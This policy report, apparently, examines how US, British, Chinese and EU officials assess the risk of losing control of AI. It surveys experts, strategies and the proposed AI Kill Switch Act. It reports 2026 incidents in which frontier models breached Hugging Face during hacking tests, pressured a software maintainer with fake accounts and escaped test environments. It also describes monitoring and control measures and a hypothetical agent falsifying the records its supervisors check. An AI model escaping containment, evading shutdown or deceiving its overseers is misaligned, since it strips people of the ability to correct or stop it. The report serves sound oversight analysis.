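Like IST's practitioners, these experts rated misuse above systems that pursue their own aims, though by a smaller margin. "Competitive dynamics" means an AI race in which developers or states release unsafe systems in their hurry to get ahead. The experts rated it as a source of catastrophe in its own right, and expected that modest efforts would cut the danger by more than half. Supporters of the race argument instead treat the pressure to race as a fixed condition their country has to respond to.

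The ranking of the risks is more reliable than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it. In forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a proven forecasting record.

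Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others do, and the experts could have interpreted "pragmatic" efforts differently. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

The three surveys asked such different questions that their figures cannot confirm one another:

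| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Brandt and Segal | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 111 | 362, of whom 237 finished | 272 |
| Link to government | 87% serve or have served | 12% work in national government | 5% work in government |
| Closest question to loss of control | Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Effect of military AI on great-power conflict | Chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe by 2030 |
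| Answer | Median of 33% | Conflict more likely | Average of about 17% |
| Smallest catastrophe that counts | More than 10 million deaths | None specified | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion |

IST's survey report and the MIT study also aren't fully independent of each other. The IST report's lead author, Tkeshelashvili, is one of the MIT study's 188 authors, many of whom also served on that study's expert panel.

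### Practitioners in other countries

All of IST's respondents were based in the United States, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the results probably don't represent views elsewhere. Comparable figures for practitioners in other countries are hard to find. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed strategists and foresight experts from around the world in autumn 2025 for *Welcome to 2036*. But that survey covers the main forces that could shape the next decade, and its respondents include consultants, academics and company staff as well as officials, so it is a poor guide to how British or French security officials judge the risk of losing control of AI.

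The lack of evidence matters most for China, because a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reason to hold back. American officials who assume that China will race regardless are also assuming something about how seriously Chinese officials take that danger. A confidential survey could test that second assumption, although Chinese officials might not feel free to answer honestly.

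## What the United States government has done about the risk

Many of the current and former officials in IST's survey think AI could escape human control within ten years. Yet the government's main policy documents on AI in defence and intelligence never use the term "loss of control", though two come close to the idea. All of the documents predate July and August 2026, when several frontier models broke out of their tests and members of Congress began to ask what had happened.

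### Warnings before 2025

In 2022 the State Department commissioned a study of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a small American company. The report, published in March 2024, carried a notice that it did not represent the department's views. Gladstone named two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control over AI, and thought they could threaten human survival. It urged Congress to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, but Congress passed no such ban.

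In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 told the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, to check whether new frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. The centre also had to check whether a model could carry out malicious actions by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models. These last two tests are relevant to loss of control because they concern what an AI system might do without a malicious person directing it. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

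### Four positions on speed and control

Officials and lawmakers have since taken four positions that bear directly on the risk. In December 2025 Congress passed *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a part of the annual defence policy law that orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI. Three weeks later Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy (2026) for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. At the end of that month CIA director John Ratcliffe set out his agency's attitude to AI.

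| | Is loss of control named? | How the risk is weighed | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence law, December 2025 | No, but it covers humans' ability to override AI | As something to study and plan for | The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | No, though "imperfect alignment" appears once | As smaller than the risk of moving slowly | Nobody in particular |
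| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | No, but systems must be "controllable" | Speed and control are both required, and neither comes first | Agency heads, for the systems they adopt |

Ratcliffe's position is the simplest. He said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He is right that no such approach exists, but few people are asking for one. In that statement he treats risk as a single quantity and mentions neither loss of control nor who would answer for it. He does not distinguish a translation tool that makes mistakes from an agent that nobody can stop. An agency can correct its course after translation mistakes, but not after a severe loss of control.

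### The Pentagon's wager

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes him to mean the alignment of AI systems. But the surrounding sentences are about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant that offices would sometimes be out of step with one another. In that case, the strategy doesn't weigh AI misalignment at all. If The Decoder is right, the strategy weighs it in one sentence, without estimating either risk.

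The rest of the strategy is clearer about what should happen when caution and speed conflict. Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and officials must approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The chief digital and AI officer must report every month on how fast the main projects deploy AI. The unclassified text requires no similar report on whether the systems stay within their limits.

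Thirty days is enough for some testing, such as CAISI's 22-day assessment of GLM-5.2, but much too short for a serious investigation of why a model misbehaves. For example, AISI published its analysis of one such case in October, about three months after the incident.

The strategy concerns the military use of AI rather than building more powerful models, so it doesn't directly speed up the race to AGI. It matters for loss of control because it gives AI systems more access, one of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to The Decoder, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main platform for generative AI, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million, half of the department's staff, by June 2026. Using a chatbot to draft memos is less dangerous than another of Hegseth's projects, which would develop AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign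 planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

Supporters of the strategy can argue that a slow army loses battles and that many of the blockers are paperwork with no bearing on safety, which is surely true of some. Hegseth also left in place the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgement over the use of force. The emphasis on speed didn't begin with him. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts this as the third such strategy in four years.

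Few practitioners in IST's survey strongly favoured speed over safety, and their main worry about military AI was that operations would move too fast for commanders to control. Hegseth, by contrast, treats faster operations as a measure of success. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy.

### A committee for AGI

The defence law does more to address powerful future AI than the strategy does. It requires the AI Futures Steering Committee to form a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI, to assess how people could override AI through technical or other controls, and to propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) noted that Congress wanted top officers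 on the committee, whose members include the second-in-command of each armed service. LawAI, a research organisation, counts the committee among the law's most notable AI provisions, along with a requirement for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses.

Congress asked how the Pentagon should adopt AI systems with the risks in mind, not whether it should avoid or delay some kinds. It gave as much attention to what adversaries might do with AGI. Override is also a narrower subject than loss of control, because a commander's ability to override a targeting system would not help with an AI that escapes from a company in California.

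Having the deputy secretary as one of the committee's two chairs creates an awkward conflict, because the deputy secretary also receives the monthly reports on how fast the Pentagon is deploying AI. The law only requires the committee to meet once a quarter. The committee had to exist by 1 April 2026, although public evidence of its work is hard to find. It must send Congress a report, with a public version, by 31 January 2027. Its legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, before the median practitioner in IST's survey expected AGI, which was 2032.

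### What "controllable" covers

Trump's June memorandum has the language closest to loss of control. It requires agencies to ensure that every AI system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct when necessary, and the lack of that ability is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. Steerability is another name for alignment, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on controllability and steerability, as far as their budgets allow.

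These duties apply only to systems that the national security agencies use. The memorandum also tells officials to help AI companies protect their most advanced technology from outsiders, including those who copy models through distillation, and tells the director of national intelligence to collect more information on foreign AI. Neither instruction covers a model that escapes from its American developer.

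The definition of incident response leaves another gap because it covers only "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether from malfunctions or attacks. An AI system that manages military supplies could meet its targets by quietly changing the records its supervisors check, without its performance degrading or any data leaking. A sensible official would treat this as an incident, but the definition would not oblige anyone to prepare for it.

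Trump was more specific about who may switch a system off. He required agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which the armed forces depend. This is reasonable, because a commander can't rely on a tool that its manufacturer could turn off during a battle. But the requirement could also leave a developer that noticed its model misbehaving on a military network with no way to stop it, so the government would have to notice the problem and stop the model itself.

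These measures are the responsibility of agency heads, the intelligence director, the Secretary of War and the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects government networks. They had until early October to produce a joint strategy for AI risk and standard testing methods. A classified annex was due in early September. These deadlines left officials time to consider the summer's incidents, but much of their work may be secret. The memorandum gives no role to CAISI, which Egan and colleagues wanted to lead on AI risk.

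### The official list of threats

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is the American intelligence agencies' public ranking of dangers to the country. It groups them mainly by adversary, starting with criminals and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented the next edition to the Senate on 18 March 2026 (Gabbard, 2026, *Opening Statement As Delivered*). In its section on technological challenges, the agencies single out AI and quantum computing (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). AI had become more prominent, but as something countries use against one another. *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) highlights AI's use in combat and its importance for economic competition.

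Loss of control is not one of the headline threats in either year. The agencies mostly watch foreigners, and a list of adversaries has no obvious place for an American company that loses control of its own product. The omission also partly fits the views of the practitioners in IST's survey, who ranked adversarial misuse first. But many also worried about humans ceding agency to AI, which has no comparable place on the official list. The 2027 assessment will be the first since the incidents, so it will be a good test of whether they changed the agencies' views.

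### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

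The same month, AISI found that models in its own tests had acted without permission against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the models. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into someone else's software and used fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

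On 7 August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a British government testing environment. Frontier Security, the American firm that reported the escape, blamed inadequate controls. The newspaper also mentioned similar breaches involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

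Kimi K3's escape gives some support to people who worry about careless Chinese developers, because anyone can download the model. But American companies had the same trouble, so winning the race would not by itself have prevented it. Kimi K3 had trailed far behind the best American models in July's hacking tests, so a model apparently doesn't need to be the best at hacking to get out of a badly secured test.

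None of this amounted to loss of control in the full sense, because people could still step in. Senator Josh Hawley later complained that OpenAI's researchers knew their agents had gone rogue but did not take more drastic action. If he is right, people's judgement failed as well as the technical barriers, which is a separate worry because being able to shut down an AI system is of little use if the people in charge hesitate to do it.

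### What Congress asked for

Soon after the incidents, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their models. On 6 August, after further incidents, Lieu said in an interview that Congress needed to pass it "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

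Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September. According to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, he asked the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October and to provide internal documents. He called its handling of the test "reckless" and objected that it had redacted important details from its report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had also investigated, but their inquiry was incomplete and limited in scope.

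Besides hacking, Hawley's letter raised the risk of human extinction. He cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hawley, a senator from the president's party, was taking that danger more seriously than most practitioners in IST's survey, who thought extinction very unlikely.

The same day, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for judging the risks of its models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had identified the problem his request addressed, which is that companies hold most of the evidence. OpenAI told the senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

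Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, announcing a bill that week to ban superintelligence and to pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Of these requests, only his was for the kind of restraint that the race argument is mainly used against. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

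Before the summer, Goldstein had predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that political deadlock over AI safety would last for years. He pointed out that the United States had no federal standards for reporting AI safety problems, and he saw a coalition of leading companies as the only plausible way forward. Congress responded quickly, which is evidence against his prediction, but it had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026. Coxon's complaint is a reason to doubt Goldstein's coalition proposal, because companies preoccupied with beating one another are unlikely to slow down together without outside pressure.

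### The kill switch

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, is the most detailed of the proposals. U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The bill has four kinds of incident:

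- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour that nobody intended;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to slow down or shut down the system. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily income of a company making $500 million a year but less than a fifth of that of one making $40 billion. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

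The bill would fill some of the gaps that RAND's researchers found in emergency planning. Under it, the department would consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. These would give officials some of the selective tools that the players in the Robot Insurgency exercise lacked. The bill's reporting deadline of 15 days is weaker than the 24 hours in the 2025 proposal for an incident regime.

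A more serious problem is that the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense for experiments in which researchers deliberately tempt a model to resist shutdown, because otherwise they would have to report every result. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and AISI and Frontier Security were also running tests, so a company's lawyers could argue that the law did not cover any of those incidents. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that a model which has left that environment is no longer in a test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the lawyers might win.

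Outside tests, the definition is very broad, like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. Lieu and Moran could fix both problems by counting any unauthorised action that affects people or computers outside a test, and by setting a minimum level of harm or danger.

The timing explains part of the mismatch. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so its drafters probably did not have the Hugging Face breach in mind. The sponsors still presented it as an answer to that breach when they introduced it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also mentions the June order against Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law.

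A shutdown switch would stop only the copies of a model that the developer still runs. It would not stop copies that the model had made of itself on other people's computers, or copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. The bill would therefore help most early in an incident and least in the worst cases. It might also conflict with Trump's order that no company should be able to disable the military's AI, unless Congress made an exception or the armed forces held their own switch.

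The bill's supporters don't accept that safety has to slow development. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, and Moran said that AI should keep advancing. They are probably right that maintaining an off switch would barely delay development. This makes the bill easier to pass in a Congress that fears China, but it also means the bill avoids the hardest choice, since it would slow a developer only after something had gone wrong.

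### A new threat or an old one

Officials may be starting to see loss of control of AI as a national security threat, or they may be treating it as a branch of cybersecurity and not changing their approach. There is evidence for both interpretations, sometimes in the same document.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees Trump's memorandum and an executive order of 2 June as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, reads the same memorandum as an attack on safeguards. They can both be right, depending on which earlier policy is used for comparison. Trump's June policy is more cautious than his policy in January 2025, when he set out to remove limits on AI companies, but less cautious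 than Biden's.

The details mostly support the cybersecurity reading. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), which summarises the 2 June order, warns of models that can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. These abilities could let a system escape, but the administration usually emphasises the danger of an enemy using them. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's aims as faster adoption and better protection from foreign theft and manipulation. Even the kill switch bill would operate through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Van Hollen wanted cybersecurity agencies to get OpenAI's information.

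Treating an escaped model as a cybersecurity problem is partly sensible, because stopping a rogue agent takes many of the same measures as stopping a human hacker, such as isolating networks, limiting permissions and keeping good logs. But this approach tends to leave out the reason for the escape. Besides improving containment, the company needs to know why its model tried to escape, because the company may be about to give the same model to millions of customers.

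AISI strengthened its test environments and then separately investigated how alignment failures had contributed to the incident. The public American response has concentrated on containment. Hawley is a partial exception, since he asked about models "going rogue" and about extinction, but he has no power to make the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies study either.

The evidence suggests that the government is divided. Some members of Congress, from both parties, now treat loss of control as a security threat in its own right. The executive branch wants controllable systems for its own use, but has not treated a developer's loss of control as a reason to change its pace. In September, Trump dismissed the idea that a developer could lose control. Drafts of the following year's defence bill show little sign of a shift. The provisions that LawAI highlights concern autonomous weapons, AI procurement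 and adversaries' capabilities.

Premise 4 requires comparing the harm of falling behind with the harm of losing control, but almost nobody in either branch has publicly done so. Hegseth stated a conclusion without giving his reasoning, and the sponsors of the kill switch bill chose a measure that imposes so little burden that they could avoid the comparison. The steering committee will have to come closer to making it, because its report must explain how people could override systems more capable than any that exist today, in a department that wants each new model in service within a month.

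## How Britain, China and other governments judge the risk

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the risk of losing control of AI in October 2025, though American intelligence agencies do not include that risk among the main threats on their public list. China's internet regulator had already overseen a document, published in September 2024, that described a future in which AI might compete with humans for control. Britain and China have both acknowledged the risk in writing, but far less of what they have written requires anyone to act.

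### British intelligence chiefs

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, discussed AI near the end of his annual speech on 16 October 2025, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China (*MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum, 2025). He began with misuse, such as terrorists using AI for weapons research and states using it to manipulate elections. He then said that MI5 also had to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

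McCallum called these "potential future risks", said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and described himself as a tech optimist. But he also said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never "mean" to. He was asking MI5, which spends most of its time on people with hostile intentions, to prepare for harm that might not be intended. He gave no probability or date. He had discussed China earlier in the speech, but he did not suggest that Britain must choose between guarding against China and guarding against AI.

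By McCallum's next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, several frontier models had broken out of tests, including some at AISI. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that the misuse he feared most was terrorists developing bioweapons, and that he also saw AI as a risk in itself. He said people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". The year before, he had talked about systems escaping oversight, which they could do without being smarter than people.

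He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a unit inside MI5 that draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is MI5's third such centre, after its units on terrorism and state threats, and would be well suited to run the AI warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed. It is unclear whether the centre will publish a threat level.

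McCallum wants the centre to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments don't offer competing views. That makes sense for factual questions, such as whether a terrorist cell used AI to plan an attack. A single version could do harm when the question is the risk of losing control of AI, because informed people disagree about it as widely as the practitioners in IST's survey did. A minister who saw only the midpoint of their estimates would learn little. On the day of the speech, OpenAI told a committee of MPs that more incidents with rogue AI might come to light, so even the factual record may have been incomplete.

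Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, was blunter at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* quotes her as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "imminent". She wanted mechanisms to ensure that AI's capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". Much of the speech concerned misuse, and ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) highlighted her forecast of widespread cyber disruption. The same week, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI risked advancing beyond human control.

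In 14 months, British officials have therefore gone from describing a potential future risk to saying that safeguards are needed now. Metreweli described self-improvement as "imminent", though, and people could keep control of a system that improves itself. She said that MI6 was "with the labs" and had a privileged view of the danger. That may be true, but it also means that outsiders can't check her judgement against the evidence.

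John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, responded to her the same day at a defence forum in California. He described AI's potential to help with disease, food and water, and said that, as with any technology, people should make sure it was "being properly directed for the right things". His answer covers misuse quite well but doesn't address the risk that a system stops following human instructions.

### What Britain has done about it

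Most of the British government's technical work on loss of control takes place at the AI Security Institute (AISI). A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, which McCallum's 2025 warning had prompted, describes two teams there. The control team designs and tests ways to stop AI systems undermining human control. In one method, AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and people audit it. The alignment team funds research into making AI systems do what people intend, preferably with little human supervision, since people could not check everything a very capable system does. AISI lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among its partners, so its findings can reach the security agencies.

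In December 2025 AISI reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. According to the Lords briefing, experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about whether or when they would be able to. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". None of these statements includes a probability. The government's National Risk Register scores many emergencies for likelihood and impact, but its 2023 edition left AI out of the scoring because it treated AI as a chronic risk, the kind that builds up over time.

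The briefing also mentions two ways of losing control that are relevant to racing. Competitive pressure can lead organisations to automate more than they can properly oversee, and people may deliberately build a system that is hard to control to protect it from interference. An army that hardens its AI against an enemy's attempts to switch it off could also make it harder for its own officers to switch off.

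As of January 2026, Britain had no law specifically about AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, but in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". Guidance for regulators says it is vital to be able to intervene in an AI system's operations and interrupt them if necessary, but the principles behind the guidance are not set in law. The government commissioned Somani and colleagues' RAND study of emergency planning. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wants a law banning superintelligence.

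A purely British ban would have a limited effect, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. In the inequality for premise 4, British restraint has little effect on *q*, the rival's chance of winning, or *r*, the chance of losing control, though it might change both slightly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain therefore has less reason than the United States to worry that caution will make it lose the race, and more reason to care about what other countries' developers do. Metreweli made the second point when she said that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

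She said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a global agreement, and that developers should open their laboratories to testing in the meantime. Since regulation would lag behind the technology, she wanted people to develop an "adaptive moral framework" without waiting for anyone to compel them. Voluntary restraint is a weak substitute for law, since even Anthropic won't commit to the strictest precautions alone.

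### What China's framework says

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces China's official concern to the first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024. According to the framework, nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. American and British researchers also watch for the first two of these behaviours.

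The second version came out on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the new version refines the classification of risks and adds principles for grading them. The new version also makes the scenario more specific by having AI make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts to gather resources. It adds a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

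Sheehan and Singer (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, analyse the framework in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They explain that two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China published it, one that writes technical standards and one that responds to computer emergencies. Contributors included leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. An appendix to the framework lists loss of control first among its principles and says people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations" the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

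The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document on AI *anquan* may cover hackers and forbidden political content as well as systems that escape. The framework also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from AI how to make them, which is misuse. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents would therefore overstate how often they use the phrase in this report's sense. But the scenario of a power-seeking AI clearly fits that sense, as does an expert commentary on the regulator's website that describes AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival.

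Writers differ on whether China regards this as a matter of national security or of development. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in another commentary on the same website, said the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Sheehan and Singer judge that the Chinese government still gives development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric. Loss of control is one of nearly 30 risks in the framework, and binding Chinese rules have so far mostly controlled political content.

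China has done some emergency planning. Its national emergency response plan has listed AI safety alongside epidemics and cyberattacks since 2025. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. That context suggests the term refers more to something like the runaway invoice agent, or at worst a serious but recoverable incident, than to an AI that seizes power.

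One-click control has the same weakness as the American kill switch bill, and that weakness matters more in China, where companies release several of their best models for anyone to download. The 2025 framework acknowledges that flaws in an open model can spread to everything others build from it. The only technical remedy it proposes is to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

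### Whether China means it

A sceptic could dismiss all this as diplomacy. Beijing wants other countries to see it as a responsible power, and it can talk about human control without giving anything up. The framework came with an official English translation, and its first version was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic project.

Sheehan and Singer tested this suspicion and mostly rejected it. The regulator released the second framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. At the UN, China promoted a different initiative, encouraging other countries to spread AI through their economies. The framework also led to work on standards within China. Four months after the first version, the standards body drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after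 the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of its use.

The division of labour among Chinese institutions supports the same conclusion. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the cyberspace regulator will focus on its domestic system while the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization speaks for China and its partners abroad. If so, the people who wrote about AI seizing power are not the ones mainly responsible for impressing foreign audiences.

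Bill Drexel's sceptical report also counts against the diplomatic reading. If Beijing benefits from developing countries' dislike of American warnings about extinction, as Drexel argues, it has little reason to publicise scenarios in which AI competes with humanity for power. It might still do so to reassure Western governments, but the framework would be an odd way to reassure them.

The evidence that China has a strong policy is weaker than the evidence that its concern is sincere. The standards that had taken effect by October 2025 included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which do nothing to stop a system from escaping. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic advocates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight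 developers, lists published safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor The Straits Times gives a figure for China's spending on preventing loss of control.

China can enforce AI rules when it wants to, as the delay to Baidu's ERNIE-Bot showed. It might eventually do the same for loss of control because, as Sheehan and Singer suggest, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Communist Party's control. The party insists on controlling every powerful institution, so it has a selfish reason to fear such a system, which is usually a more reliable motive than diplomacy. For now, the most plausible reading is that China is really concerned about loss of control but imposes only light obligations to prevent it.

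Statements by China's leaders are weaker evidence of how seriously the government takes the risk than they seem. Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". This matters because Chinese officials take their cues from such phrases when they come from the top leadership. But he was addressing an international audience, and almost any head of government could say the same without changing any policy. In August a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A law requiring developers to prove they could stop their systems would be much better evidence.

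In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, raised a different concern, writing that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. His warning closely resembles the American threat assessment, which presents AI mostly as something that foreigners use. It is also a clear example of Jervis's security dilemma, because Chen sees a threat that China must answer in the same models that American officials see as a way to stay safe.

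His article shows why it is risky to infer China's position from its regulators alone. The officials who wrote about losing control oversee the internet and technical standards. If the leadership had to choose between slowing down and catching up, the security ministry and the armed forces would also have a say, and they may weigh the danger differently.

### Europe's systemic risk

The European Union has gone further than Britain or China in addressing the danger through law. Its AI Act imposes obligations on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The code of practice that helps companies comply treats loss of control as one of four such risks, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. A developer's safety framework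 that METR (2025) has posted online uses the same four.

The important measure, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, requires companies that sign the code to use their risk assessments to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model, depending on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also make particular people responsible for those risks. Because the measure covers development as well as release, it could stop a company before the company has a dangerous system on its own computers, whereas the American kill switch bill would apply only after an incident.

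This is a mild form of the restraint that the race argument opposes. The developer is the first to judge what is acceptable, and a developer that fears its rivals has a motive to be lenient. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of these obligations.

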